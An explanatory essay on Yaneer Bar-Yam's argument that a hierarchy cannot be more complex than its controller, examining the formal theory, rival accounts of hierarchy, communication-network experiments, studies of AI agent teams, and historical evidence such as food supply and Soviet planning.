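# Yaneer Bar-Yam on the limits of hierarchy and central control

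## Bar-Yam's argument that a hierarchy is limited by the person at its top

Yaneer Bar-Yam is an American physicist who studies complex systems, whose behaviour depends on how their many parts relate to one another, not just on the parts themselves. He received his doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1984 and became president of the New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI), an independent research centre, in 1997, according to NECSI's *Curriculum Vitae* (2021). Since the 1990s he has argued that an organization that one person runs through a chain of command cannot, as a whole, do anything more complex than that person can handle. He infers that hierarchies had to give way to networks once the demands on societies exceeded that limit.

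An early version of the argument appears in *Human Civilization II*, a chapter of Bar-Yam's 1997 textbook *Dynamics of Complex Systems*. General readers are more likely to find it in his encyclopedia article *Complexity rising* (2002) or his popular book *Making Things Work* (2004). The reasoning is nearly the same in all three, but he states one of the premises more confidently in some than in others.

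### Complexity, scale and the complexity profile

Complexity is a quantity here. Bar-Yam, in *Human Civilization I*, the preceding chapter of the textbook, defines it as the amount of information needed to describe a system. How long a description has to be depends on how many other things the system might have been doing, so the measure comes down to counting possibilities. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2019), in *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications*, give the formula C = log₂ N, where N is the number of possible behaviours and C is the complexity in bits. A light bulb that is either on or off has a complexity of one bit. A device with eight settings has a complexity of three. (Strictly, the formula gives a maximum, because one can save space by giving the commoner behaviours shorter descriptions.)

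A system's possible behaviours include its responses to every situation it might face. Two bits describe a computer's answer to a multiple-choice question with four options. But if nobody knows in advance which question will come up, the computer must be able to answer any question, and the number of ways to respond to all of them is enormous. Likewise, the complexity of a company's or an army's work lies in the range of situations it has to be ready for.

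Scale is the number of parts that act together in a single behaviour. The formal definition in Bar-Yam's 2002 article also includes the behaviour's spatial extent, duration, momentum and energy, but for organizations the number of coordinated parts matters most.

The complexity profile combines the two ideas. It is a curve that gives, for each scale, the amount of information needed to describe everything the system does at that scale or larger. A longer version of the encyclopedia article, Bar-Yam's *Complexity Rising* with glossary and figures, compares moving to finer scales to sharpening the focus of a camera that keeps the whole system in view. Zooming in would be the wrong comparison, because a zoom loses sight of the rest of the system.

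He distinguishes three cases, each with its own shape of curve:

- **Independent parts**, such as the molecules of a gas or people milling about in a crowd. Up close there is a vast amount to describe. From a distance there is almost nothing, because when one person leaves a spot another fills it. The curve starts high and drops at once.
- **Parts moving alike**, such as the atoms of a cannonball or the soldiers of a marching army. Whoever has described the motion of the whole has described the motion of each part. The curve is low and flat, and it reaches all the way to the largest scale.
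- **Specialized parts that are coordinated**, such as the cells of a human body or the staff of a corporation. Groups of many different sizes act together while staying partly independent of other groups, so every sharpening of the focus brings out something new. The curve falls gradually.

How complex something is therefore depends on how much detail we describe it in. In *Making Things Work*, Bar-Yam imagines mixing up all the atoms of a person until they look like a vat of murky water. The vat takes longer to describe atom by atom than the person did, but the person is far more complex at any coarser level.

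Parts that act together give up some of their freedom to act separately. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam state this as a conservation rule. For a fixed set of parts, each with a fixed set of possible behaviours, the area under the complexity profile stays the same however the parts are organized. Suppose, for example, that four workers can each do one of two things, so describing each worker's behaviour takes one bit. Each column gives the bits needed to describe behaviours that involve at least the number of workers in its heading.

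| Arrangement | 1 worker | 2 workers | 3 workers | 4 workers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four independent | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| One pair acting together, two workers alone | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All four acting alike | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The rule holds exactly only while the workers and the actions available to them stay the same. A factory can raise the whole curve by hiring people or buying machines. Even putting two people in touch can raise it, because each can now take a new action, talking to the other.

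### Coordination through one person

Bar-Yam's argument concerns an idealized hierarchy, in which people communicate only with their boss and their subordinates. Someone who wants to do something with a colleague in the next office has to ask the boss, who tells the colleague. If the two have different bosses, the request goes up the hierarchy to a superior they share and then back down. Bar-Yam calls this influence of one person on another "control", and it need not involve coercion.

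The purpose of such a structure is to let one person, the controller, direct what the organization does as a whole without directing every member. Managers filter information on its way up, so that the controller sees a simplified picture, and they add detail to orders on their way down. A chief executive does not have to know what each employee is doing each minute. He or she does have to know about, or decide, whatever affects a large part of the organization. The limit comes out of that requirement:

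1. Low-level managers coordinate small parts of the organization and higher ones coordinate larger parts. Parts that are far apart on the chart share no superior except the controller.
2. So whenever one of these distant parts has to adjust to another, the adjustment passes through the controller.
3. The controller's own words and actions must therefore reflect every influence that such parts have on one another.
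4. What one person can say and do has a finite complexity, which Bar-Yam estimates from the storage that video of a person takes up.
5. The organization's collective behaviour, so far as it consists of distant parts affecting one another, can therefore be no more complex than the controller.

Bar-Yam also describes this limit in terms of bandwidth, since all the coordination has to fit within what one person can process. A hierarchy can use ten thousand people to carry out one person's decision. This makes the behaviour larger in scale but no more complex than the decision.

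Bar-Yam defines the limit most carefully in the 1997 chapter. Suppose an organization has N members, each with a maximum complexity of C₀. If they worked with no coordination, a full description of what everyone was doing could be as long as N × C₀. In a hierarchy the description has to be a good deal shorter, because the members' work is correlated, but it can still be much longer than C₀. The complexity must stay below C₀ only at the scale of the whole organization. Bar-Yam's argument therefore allows a firm of ten thousand to do more than its chief executive could do alone. The limit applies only at the scale, and to the aspect of behaviour, that the controller actually controls, so a general who decides only the direction of march doesn't limit how many ways the soldiers can cook their dinner.

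His extreme case of control is a muscle. Nerve cells trigger the contraction and many muscle cells carry it out together, so a description of the contraction need be no longer than a description of the nerve signal. An exercise in the same chapter adds that when the whole organization must respond to news, it can respond no faster than the person at the top, because the news has to reach that person first.

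Two historical examples show how much hierarchies can differ below the limit. In the Roman legion, the parts move nearly alike. Each soldier's behaviour is simple, mostly marching, and a great many soldiers repeat it for a long time, which gives the legion an impact on a very large scale. Commanders have to pass down little more than basic instructions such as which way to go, and one commander can supervise many men directly. The factory that built Ford's Model T also reduced each person's work to a repeated task, but the tasks differed and had to fit together to produce one car. The factory therefore has more complexity than the legion and somewhat less scale, and its managers have many more instructions to give. In *Making Things Work*, Bar-Yam infers that each manager must supervise fewer people. The number of people directly under one manager is called the branching ratio. As its work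 becomes more varied, a hierarchy lowers this ratio by adding managers and layers.

Adding layers of middle managers works for variety among individuals. It relieves the lower levels, but the person at the top must still handle the dependencies between distant divisions. Once the collective behaviour has to be more complex than one person, adding layers no longer works. People can then coordinate only through lateral connections, dealing with each other directly instead of going through a common superior.

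In 2019, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam moved the bottleneck slightly, from how much can pass through the controller to how well the people at the top can choose. They point out that a tightly controlled organization could be capable of a great many large-scale actions and still have nobody at the top able to tell which action is right. Choosing is much harder than the number of actions suggests, since 10 actions can be paired off with 10 conditions in 3,628,800 ways. They also write of the "group of people at the top", where the earlier texts had a single individual. This is a bigger concession than it seems, because a committee whose members talk freely is already a small network, and there is no obvious reason why its capacity should equal that of any one member.

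### Why an organization needs to be complex

A limit on complexity harms an organization only if its work is complex, so Bar-Yam needs a second premise to conclude that hierarchies fail. The premise is that a system survives only if it is at least as complex as the part of its environment it must respond to. This is a version of the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. If 100 situations each require a different response, a system with 10 possible actions will fail in most of them. A system with 100 actions could still fail by choosing the wrong one.

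Bar-Yam extends Ashby by requiring the match to hold at every scale at which the environment makes demands. He illustrates this in *Making Things Work* with limbs. A wolf uses all four legs to move its whole body, which is action at the largest scale the animal has. A human runs on two legs and is slower, but has two hands free for finer and far more varied work. Which design is better depends on whether the environment favors running or handling things.

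The parts of an organization also have to match the parts of its task. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam imagine two 200-pound couches and four people who can each lift 100 pounds. The four are two pairs of friends, and each person can coordinate only with their own friend. Both couches move if each pair takes one, but neither moves if the friends split up, because the two people at each couch can't coordinate. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam conclude, as a rule of thumb, that decisions about things that depend on each other should be made together, and decisions about independent things should be made separately.

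Bar-Yam cites biology as evidence that survival tracks complexity. Mammals have from several to dozens of offspring, frogs have thousands, fish have millions, and some insects have as many as billions, yet on average only about one per parent lives to reproduce. He interprets these numbers as a measure of how much less complex each kind of animal is than its surroundings. This inference is loose because the number of offspring also depends on how much care parents give each one.

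The argument from competition is stronger. Much of an organization's environment consists of other organizations. When one company learns to make more kinds of decisions correctly, its rivals face a more complex environment and must do the same or fail. Bar-Yam compares this to an arms race. Competition can therefore keep the demand rising even when nothing in the natural world has changed.

The argument does not establish when the demands on an organization exceed what one person can handle, and Bar-Yam's wording on this changes. In the 1997 chapter he writes that to explain the shift away from hierarchy "we must assume" that the demands have recently become more complex than an individual. He also tells readers to set aside proof, and offers his case as a reasonable one to which counterarguments are possible. Five years later, the encyclopedia article states as fact that the demands have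 passed this point, and uses that claim as the basis for a history from ancient empires to present-day networks. There is no new measurement of the demands between the two publications. A reader could accept both the limit and the need to match the demands, and still doubt that most organizations face demands beyond that limit.

### Hybrids, networks and the brain

Bar-Yam's limit applies to the extent that a single person is in control. In *Making Things Work*, he writes that real organizations are hybrids, in which plenty of people talk to each other and decide what to do without asking anyone above them. He also thinks hierarchy suits large, simple tasks, because it lets many people act on one person's decision. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam write that no type of hierarchy is inherently better than any other. A tightly controlled hierarchy does badly when its lower levels face a lot of variation,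 and a loosely controlled one does badly when everyone has to act at the same time.

He is just as wary of enthusiasm for networks, organizations that people coordinate mainly through lateral connections. Bar-Yam complains that people use "integrated" and "interconnected" as if they meant "good", and writes that distributed control is "not a panacea". Connecting people at random does not produce complex behaviour. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam note that if lateral connections are too strong, everyone copies everyone else and the group thinks as a herd. If they are too weak, people go their own ways.

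One of Bar-Yam's examples shows how extra connections can reduce what a system can do. A fully connected network of artificial neurons stores nine short sentences. Dividing it into three sections, one for each word of the sentence, reduces that to three. But the divided network can combine any stored first word with any stored second and third word, so it recognizes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 sentences, 24 of which were never stored. Separation helps when the things a system handles are independent. Bar-Yam applies this to groups of people, who he thinks should be connected where the demands on them are linked and not otherwise.

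"Network" also covers structures that have little in common, which Bar-Yam illustrates by comparing two systems in the human body. The immune system consists of many kinds of cell, most of which can move about, sense their surroundings, signal to one another and attack intruders. At any moment a huge number of them are doing different things in different places. Their actions rarely add up to anything visible from outside, so the system has great complexity at a very small scale and little at larger ones. The nerves and muscles instead produce one or a few large movements at a time, such as taking a step or lifting an arm, with a great many cells in each muscle contracting together. Their complexity shows over time, because each movement is a choice among many and the next one can be different. Neither system can do the other's job, since white blood cells cannot stop a car door from closing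 on a finger and muscles cannot fight a virus.

The brain controls the whole body's movement centrally, but it is a network in which no single neuron receives all the incoming signals and sends all the outgoing ones. A commander at the top of a hierarchy does fill that role, and hears only from the few officers directly below. Bar-Yam concludes that centralized control differs from hierarchical control, and that a central command can work well when its decisions are made in a distributed way. An organization can therefore keep a headquarters and act as one body on a large scale without running into the limit, provided that the decisions made at headquarters do not all have to pass through one person.

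The example of the brain may not prove much about organizations. Neurons are very simple, so a network of them can easily be more complex than a single neuron. It is harder for a network of people to be more complex than one person. Bar-Yam claims only that this is possible, and grants that an arbitrary network may be no more complex than the individuals in it.

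## Does the limit follow from the theory?

*Multiscale variety in complex systems* (Bar-Yam, 2004) extends Ashby's law of requisite variety to every scale and presents the result as a formal account of the limits of hierarchical control. The extended law is now a theorem, but it does not refer to bosses or subordinates. Deriving a limit on hierarchies from it requires an added assumption about who can communicate with whom, and the resulting limit is narrower than the one Bar-Yam usually states.

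### Ashby's law and its extension to every scale

Ashby's law, that a regulator needs a different response for each situation that requires one, can also be stated in bits. Let H(Y) be the average number of bits needed to describe the situation, and H(X) the average number needed to describe the response. If no two situations share a response, anyone who sees the response can work out the situation, so H(X) must be at least H(Y).

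In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958), Ashby relates the law to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, about how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message. A regulator resembles such a channel because the amount of disturbance it can cancel depends on how much information gets through it. This is close to Bar-Yam's later picture of a boss with limited bandwidth.

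But Ashby's law treats the regulator as a single unit. An army of ants has enough possible behaviours to satisfy the law and still cannot move a large object unless many ants push together. Bar-Yam extended the law to every scale to cover such cases.

For years the extended law had no general proof. The older definition of the complexity profile obeyed Bar-Yam's rule, from *Multiscale Complexity / Entropy*, that the area under the curve stays constant. However, adding a part to a system could lower that profile at large scales even if the existing parts stayed the same. A system could therefore deal with its environment perfectly well and still be measured as less complex than that environment. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam fixed this with a new family of profiles in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022). They acknowledge that many analyses had already relied on the law implicitly,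 and the 2025 journal version lists management, military defence and governance among the subjects of those analyses.

They first define when a system matches its environment. Each part of the system has its own set of conditions that call for different responses, and the system matches if no part ever responds the same way to two of its conditions. Their example is two thermostats in separate rooms. The thermostats must be able to switch independently if the rooms need heat at unrelated times, and their behaviour must be linked if the rooms' needs are linked.

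To measure complexity at each scale, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam cut the system in two, then cut one of the pieces in two, and continue until only single parts remain. Complexity at scale 1 is the information needed to describe the whole system. At scale 2 it is the information shared by the two pieces from the first cut, at scale 3 the information shared by the two pieces from the second cut, and so on. The information two pieces share is the number of bits that knowing one saves in describing the other.

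They prove that a system that matches its environment is at least as complex as the environment at every scale. This holds however one divides the system, provided one divides the environment in the same way. The proof relies on the lemma that if two parts each match their own conditions, the parts share at least as much information with each other as the conditions do.

Satisfying the law is necessary but not sufficient for success, so the law can show that an organization is bound to fail but not that it will succeed. For example, a pair of thermostats wired backwards would satisfy it, because each still responds differently to different conditions, even though they would heat warm rooms and leave cold ones cold.

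### The trade-off between scales

To see how the measure works, suppose eight workers each make one yes-or-no choice. If they choose independently, describing all their choices takes 8 bits and the groups on either side of any cut share no information, so complexity is 8 at scale 1 and 0 at larger scales. If they form four pairs whose members always choose alike, the description takes only 4 bits. When the first cut separates the members of every pair, the two groups share 4 bits, so complexity is 4 at scales 1 and 2. If all eight choose alike, the description takes 1 bit and the groups separated by every cut share that bit, so complexity is 1 at each scale from 1 to 8. The area under the profile is 8 in all three cases.

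The order of the cuts matters more than this suggests. If an analyst first separated the four pairs from one another and then split each pair, the profile would be 4 at scale 1, 0 at scales 2 to 4, and 1 at scales 5 to 8. The area would still be 8, but the curve would seem to show behaviour involving up to eight workers, even though no more than two ever act together. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam recommend making the early cuts where the pieces share the most information. That is easy in this example but much harder in a company where nobody knows in advance who depends on whom.

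In his encyclopedia article, Bar-Yam states the trade-off for a system with fixed material and fixed energy, so adding energy lifts the constraint just as adding people does. Before the industrial revolution, an organization needed many people repeating the same task to produce a large effect. Engines could later produce effects on that scale, which left people free to do more varied work.

The trade-off applies to networks as well as hierarchies, so it can't be what makes hierarchies fail. The formal paper gives the example of a seven-person hierarchy, with a leader, two subordinates, and two people under each subordinate. If everyone copies the leader, the group has the complexity of one person at every scale up to 7. If the leader leaves some choices to the lower levels, complexity rises at small scales and falls at large ones. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam call their approach "purely descriptive",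 and it covers which behaviours go together but not what causes them to.

### What has to pass through the boss

A limit on hierarchies needs that missing cause. Consider two branches of an organization, A and B, that have nothing in common except a boss. Let M be everything that passes between the boss and the branches, in either direction. Someone who knew M would learn nothing more about A by watching B. A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, then implies that A and B share no more information than M contains. The lemma from the formal paper supplies the other half of the argument, because it implies that branches which respond correctly must share at least as much information as the conditions they face. Put together:

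information shared by the two branches' conditions ≤ information shared by their behaviour ≤ information passing through the boss

If the conditions are more closely linked than the boss can convey, the branches cannot match them. So there is a real limit, and it agrees with the careful version Bar-Yam gave in 1997.

This limit may restrict very little, as an example with invented numbers shows. A company has four divisions, and each settles 100 bits of business a day that no other division needs to know about. The first and second divisions also have to agree on 5 bits a day, perhaps a delivery schedule, and the third and fourth have to agree on another 5. Describing the company's behaviour each day takes 4 × 100 + 2 × 5 = 410 bits. Only 10 of those bits concern more than one division, so a head who can handle 10 bits a day is enough.

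Now suppose that every division depends on every other, with 5 bits to settle for each pair. Four divisions make six pairs, so the head has to handle 30 bits. The company's total complexity has risen by only about 5 per cent, from 410 bits to 430, but the head can no longer cope. One deputy for the first two divisions and another for the last two would handle 10 of the 30 bits, but the remaining 20 would still be twice what the head can handle.

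The limit therefore applies to the dependence between branches, and total complexity is a poor guide to it. Bar-Yam writes in the 2002 article that a group controlled by one person cannot behave in a more complex way than that person. This is true only of the behaviour in which branches adjust to one another through that person.

Even this version assumes that the branches have only the boss in common, but they usually share more. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam mention in a footnote that two unconnected thermostats will behave alike if their rooms happen to get cold at the same time. People in separate branches can likewise coordinate by looking at the same calendar or weather forecast. Markets coordinate people this way on a huge scale. Bar-Yam describes the value of a resource as a single changing number that summarizes all the interactions of the people who trade it.

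Rules let people do more with common observations. A head office can decide once that all branches close when the snow is more than 30 centimetres deep. The branches will then close together on the right days for years without anyone sending a message. The head office provides the few bits of information in the rule, and the branches get the rest by observing the weather.

Bar-Yam could answer that rules cover only what somebody foresaw, and that common observations help only if everyone can see what matters. When a machine breaks down in the factory, the sales office can't see it, so somebody has to tell them. This reply seems right to me, but it narrows the claim again. It makes the boss a bottleneck only for dependence that nobody foresaw, that the affected people cannot observe for themselves, and that they are not allowed to settle directly.

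### Rival accounts of hierarchy

Other theorists who start from the limits of individual people find more room for hierarchy than Bar-Yam does. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that complex systems are usually hierarchies, by which he meant systems made of subsystems that have their own subsystems, whether or not anybody gives orders. Such systems tend to be "nearly decomposable", meaning that interactions are much stronger within subsystems than between them. Simon's example is a building with good insulation between the rooms and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Temperatures even out within a room long before they even out across the building, so one average temperature per room is enough to work out how the rooms affect one another. If a company's divisions are like those rooms, its head can manage with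 a few totals.

In later work that offers a reply, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam explain that averages are enough when each part responds to the rest of the system as a whole, but fail when particular parts depend strongly on particular other parts. *From Big Data To Important Information* (Bar-Yam, 2016) gives the example of a flock of birds, where describing every bird gives more detail than one needs to understand the flock, and describing only the average motion gives too little. Simon and Bar-Yam could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether a typical company is more like the building or the flock, a question about companies that mathematics can't settle.

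In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), the economist Luis Garicano models a firm in which workers learn to solve common problems and pass only the exceptions up to managers, who know how to solve rarer ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each worker meets one problem a day and solves 95 per cent of them, and a manager can answer ten questions a day. One manager can then support 200 workers. Garicano's firm chooses its layers by weighing the cost of teaching people more against the cost of having them ask.

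*Why teams?* (Bar-Yam, 2017) describes a similar arrangement in health care, where someone directs each patient to the right specialist. Choosing one of 32 specialists takes 5 bits of information, however much the specialist has to know. Directing patients can therefore be far simpler than treating them.

But the problems in Garicano's model arrive one at a time, and a single person with enough knowledge can solve each of them. Bar-Yam is concerned with problems whose solutions depend on one another. A worker may not recognize such a problem as an exception, because the trouble it causes appears in another branch of the hierarchy.

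Stafford Beer, a British cyberneticist, built his theory of management on Ashby's law. In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), he accepted that managers have far less variety than the operations they manage. He wrote that they make up the difference by filtering the variety that reaches them, for example through summaries, and amplifying their own, for example by delegating. In Beer's design, the operating units largely run themselves, and the level above intervenes to hold the organization together.

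Filtering does no harm if it removes only differences that don't call for different responses. But *Special Operations Forces* (2016), a paper that applies the complexity profile to the military, points out that the details lost on the way up are the ones that small-scale decisions need. This is a good reason to leave those decisions to the lower levels, as Beer recommends. Amplification has a stricter limit. If two branches each add detail to the same order without consulting each other, the added detail is not coordinated, and the data-processing inequality still applies. Beer's methods can spare the head much local variety, but they cannot increase the number of linked choices it can settle.

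### How much one person can handle

None of this determines the size of the limit, which Bar-Yam estimates from video in *Making Things Work*. A DVD holds about two hours of compressed video, so a day of a person's life would fill about 10 DVDs, or 400 gigabits, and a life of 80 years about 300,000. He concludes that 10 DVDs are the most anyone would need to describe what a chief executive does in a day. He adds that the exact figure is not essential, only the fact that it is finite.

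The estimate measures how a person looks and sounds from a metre or two away, which has little to do with how much the person can decide. A chief executive who fidgets through a meeting produces more video data than one who sits still and approves a merger, although the decision to approve or reject takes one bit. Bar-Yam himself wrote in 2016 that a description should keep only the distinctions that matter for influencing the system, which also counts against the estimate.

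Counting words gives a much lower estimate. Someone who talks for eight hours at 150 words a minute says 72,000 words. At a generous 10 bits a word, that is 720,000 bits, and the 10 DVDs hold more than half a million times as much. Even 720,000 bits is too high for a measure of decisions, because most of what people say doesn't express a decision.

A lower figure helps Bar-Yam's argument in one way, because organizations would reach the limit sooner. But it also shows that the estimate is little help in determining when they reach it. That would require measuring the dependence between an organization's branches in the same units, and he offers no such measurement. *Why teams?* comes closer to the right quantity when it describes the limit as the number of different things a person can respond to successfully, but it gives no number.

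### Computers as controllers

The derivation does not require the controller to be human. Bar-Yam considered computers for the role but doubted that they could fill it. In the 2002 article, he discusses a program that would allocate a country's oil among its users. He objects that the computation is formally difficult, and that getting the data in and out would often rule the program out anyway. In *Making Things Work*, he argues that small children can perform much more complex tasks than computers can, such as recognizing spoken words. He wrote that computers were getting closer to deciphering speech but were not candidates for taking over complex work from people.

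The example is now out of date. In 2016, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* described a Microsoft system that made about as many errors as professional transcribers on a standard set of recorded telephone calls. Ordinary phones now turn speech into text. Getting data in and out has also become easier, since many firms record sales, stocks and deliveries electronically as they happen.

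A more capable controller raises the limit but does not remove it. In the company in which every pair of divisions has 5 bits to settle, a head who handles 10 bits can manage two divisions but not three, because three divisions make three pairs and need 15 bits. A computer that handles 1,000 bits can manage twenty divisions, which need 950 bits, but not twenty-one, which need 1,050. A hundred times the capacity allows only ten times as many divisions. Competitors can also buy similar computers, which makes the environment more demanding for everyone.

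Much like the brain in Bar-Yam's comparison, a large computer system is internally a network, so it can act as a single controller without passing everything through any one part. People may still be the bottleneck. If one person has to understand and approve every decision the computer makes, the organization can't coordinate more than that person can follow.

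## Evidence from experiments, firms and states

Psychologists were studying overloaded people at the centre of groups almost fifty years before Bar-Yam published his argument. Their experiments, which he does not rely on, test his mechanism more directly than his own historical evidence does, because the experimenter decides who can communicate with whom.

### Groups that communicate along fixed lines

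Alex Bavelas and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised the basic design. In *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, Leavitt (1949) used it on groups of five undergraduates, who sat around a partitioned table and passed notes through slots. He blocked some of the slots to control who could write to whom. In the "wheel", four people could write only to the fifth, which makes it a small idealized hierarchy. In the "circle", each person could write to two neighbours and nobody was in the centre. He also tried a chain and a Y. Five groups worked in each pattern, and each group solved fifteen problems.

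Every student received a card showing five of six symbols, with a different symbol missing from each card. The group had to find the one symbol that all five cards shared, and everyone had to know the answer. In theory, any of the four patterns can do this in eight messages, with four to bring the information to one person and four to send the answer out.

The circles were erratic, sent many messages and had no leader, but their members enjoyed the work. The wheels were steadier and needed few messages. The person at the centre of a wheel was clearly its leader and was usually content, but the other four were not.

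This is not evidence against Bar-Yam, because the person at the centre had very little information to handle. Each card is fully described by the symbol it lacks, and the five cards can be dealt in only 720 ways, so a full description of a problem takes less than 10 bits.

Later experimenters set harder problems, such as arithmetic questions whose data they divided among the group's members. Marvin Shaw, who ran many of these studies, tallied the results in a 1964 review, *Communication Networks*. On simple problems, centralized groups were faster in 14 comparisons and decentralized groups in 4. On complex problems, decentralized groups were faster in all 18. Decentralized groups made more errors in 9 of 10 comparisons on simple problems. On complex problems, they made more errors in only 1 of 10 comparisons, and centralized groups made more in 6. Shaw attributed these results to "saturation",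 an idea very close to Bar-Yam's bottleneck. The person at the centre has to read and answer everyone's messages while also working on the problem, and a hard problem makes this too much for one person.

The individual studies are less consistent than these totals. Shane (1976), in *A simulation study of one and two level hierarchical communication networks*, cites a 1969 review by Barry Collins and Bertram Raven, who found that almost any generalization about these groups had at least one study against it. For example, Leavitt's five-person wheels were faster than his circles, but Shaw found in 1954 that four-person circles were somewhat faster than wheels.

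Practice also matters. Guetzkow and Simon (1955), in *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance*, studied whether the permitted lines of communication limit a group's speed or only make it harder for the group to organize. Groups that had found an efficient routine were about equally fast whatever their communication pattern. Most experiments stopped after 60 problems or fewer. In 1968 Robert Burgess kept groups working for much longer, and wheels and circles settled at similar speeds, the wheels after 200 to 300 trials and the circles after 500 to 600. In Shane's computer simulation of the symbol task, circles and fully connected groups also ended up needing about the same number of messages.

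So the wheel's advantage on simple problems may be mostly a head start in getting organized. This can't explain why wheels did worse on complex problems, where they had the same head start. Overload still better explains that result, although nobody seems to have run the complex problems for hundreds of trials to see whether the difference lasts.

### Teams of AI agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made a similar comparison with AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps and use tools such as web search. They gave one agent and several kinds of team the same tools and about the same total computing budget. In some teams the agents reported only to a coordinator, in others they all debated directly, and in others they worked alone and a program joined their results. The table gives each team's average score as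 a percentage change from a single agent's.

| Task | No contact | Through a coordinator | Direct contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57 | +80.8 | +74.5 |
| Finding information on the web | −35 | +0.2 | +9.2 |
| Office tasks | −11 | −1.2 | +5.6 |
| Making items in the game Minecraft | −70 | −50.3 | −41.5 |

Direct contact between agents worked better than a coordinator on three of the four tasks, by fairly small margins. The coordinator did best on financial analysis, where one agent could read regulatory filings while another read the news. That fits the theory, since a coordinator has little to reconcile when the parts of a task are nearly independent.

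The Minecraft result instead concerns whether to use a team at all. One agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the item. The coordinated team divided these steps among different agents, which then used much of their budget on messages. Teams generally stopped helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of a task's problems. Coordinated teams did worse than a single agent on two further sets of tasks, software repair and command-line use. Bar-Yam's argument also implies that a network offers no advantage while one controller can handle the work.

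A coordinator can check other agents' work, an advantage that Bar-Yam's argument leaves out. Kim and colleagues estimated that agents with no contact multiplied errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for coordinated agents. The coordinator restricts the spread of errors as well as the flow of useful information.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and with newer ones a coordinator may become overloaded at a different point. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the size of agent teams building web applications. Each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams as coordination took up more of the work. The study did not compare coordinators with direct contact between agents, so it does not show which arrangement copes better with growth.

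None of these experiments shows what happens to a society. The groups are tiny and have a single agreed goal, and their members don't compete for promotion or hide bad news from the boss. The person at the hub in Shaw's studies also couldn't appoint deputies, which is the first thing an overloaded executive does. The experiments make it believable that central people become overloaded when the work gets harder, but they don't show when this happens in a company or a government.

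### From empires to networks

Bar-Yam tries to answer that question with history. In his account, kingdoms and then empires grew through military force until the fall of Rome. Most people in them did simple, repetitive work, as soldiers or as slaves on farms, in mines and on building sites, so branching ratios were high. The ratios fell as work became more varied and organizations added layers of management. This continued through the industrial revolution and well into the twentieth century, when the demands on organizations exceeded what one person could handle.

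After that point, he expects the change to reverse. People begin to coordinate directly, which makes layers of managers unnecessary, and those at the top control less of what the organization does. He compares the old hierarchy to scaffolding, because it established patterns of work that can outlast it. The more an organization depended on its hierarchy, the more drastic he expects this reversal to be.

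Bar-Yam gives eleven kinds of evidence for this in the 1997 chapter. One is a table of Central and South American governments, showing thirteen countries that went from dictatorship to democracy between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, nine of them peacefully. He considers the lack of violence important because earlier revolutions had often ended with a government much like the one they replaced. The table also marks five of the thirteen as democracies in which military leaders still had significant control.

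His other evidence includes the end of communism in the Soviet bloc, the privatization of state industries, the falling share of Americans who worked for the 500 largest companies, and the spread of outsourcing and of teams that make their own decisions. He also includes the declining dominance of men over women and of parents over children. He writes that no single item would show much, but that together they give the idea "some weight".

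How much weight Bar-Yam's examples deserve depends on how he chose them. He lists no cases in which control became more central, and he doesn't explain how he looked for any. Several of the examples also concern size rather than control. A smaller company can be more tightly run than a large one, and Bar-Yam acknowledges that company size matters to his argument only if companies are centrally controlled. Moyaux and McBurney (2008) reviewed work on centralized and decentralized decisions in economics and computer science, and complained that people on both sides often rely on informal or anecdotal evidence, a complaint that also applies to Bar-Yam's list.

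### Food supply, markets and the Soviet collapse

Bar-Yam's most persuasive example is how a large city gets its food. The city may have thousands of shops and tens of thousands of restaurants, each with its own daily needs. Fish, bread and tinned goods must be stored and transported differently, and suppliers vary enormously. The food arrives without anyone being in charge of the whole system. Bar-Yam argues that a central planner could cope only by limiting supply to a few products in a few shops, which is how he describes food supply under communism.

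He calls the city's food supply a network built on a market. Buyers and sellers in a pure market need to know only the price, but particular people in a network also adjust to each other in ways the price doesn't capture. For instance, a restaurant may buy fish at the market price, but it still has to agree with the supplier on which door to use and what to send if there is no cod.

Much of a modern city's food passes through supermarket chains, which complicates the example. Bar-Yam mentions them and says that the whole system is much larger than any chain. That is true, but a chain is a company with a head office, and it stocks far more than a few products. The city example shows that nobody needs to control everything, but not that hierarchies can handle only simple supply problems.

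The economist Friedrich Hayek had explained the weakness of central planning differently in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much of what a planner would need to know is local and soon out of date, such as which machine is idle today, and the people who know it often can't put it into a report. Prices let others act on such knowledge without having it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, so users economize without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

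Hayek and Bar-Yam reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Hayek argues that the knowledge never reaches the centre, while Bar-Yam argues that the centre couldn't process it all even if it did. A planning office whose staff conferred freely could get around Bar-Yam's limit, but it would still lack the local knowledge Hayek described.

The Soviet economy was closer to such an office than to one person giving orders. It had a large planning agency, Gosplan, and dozens of ministries. Factories also employed unofficial fixers, called *tolkachi* ("pushers"), who obtained supplies by dealing directly with other factories and officials. Bar-Yam could reasonably see the fixers as evidence that the hierarchy needed lateral connections to function at all, but their existence also makes it harder to blame the collapse on a lack of such connections.

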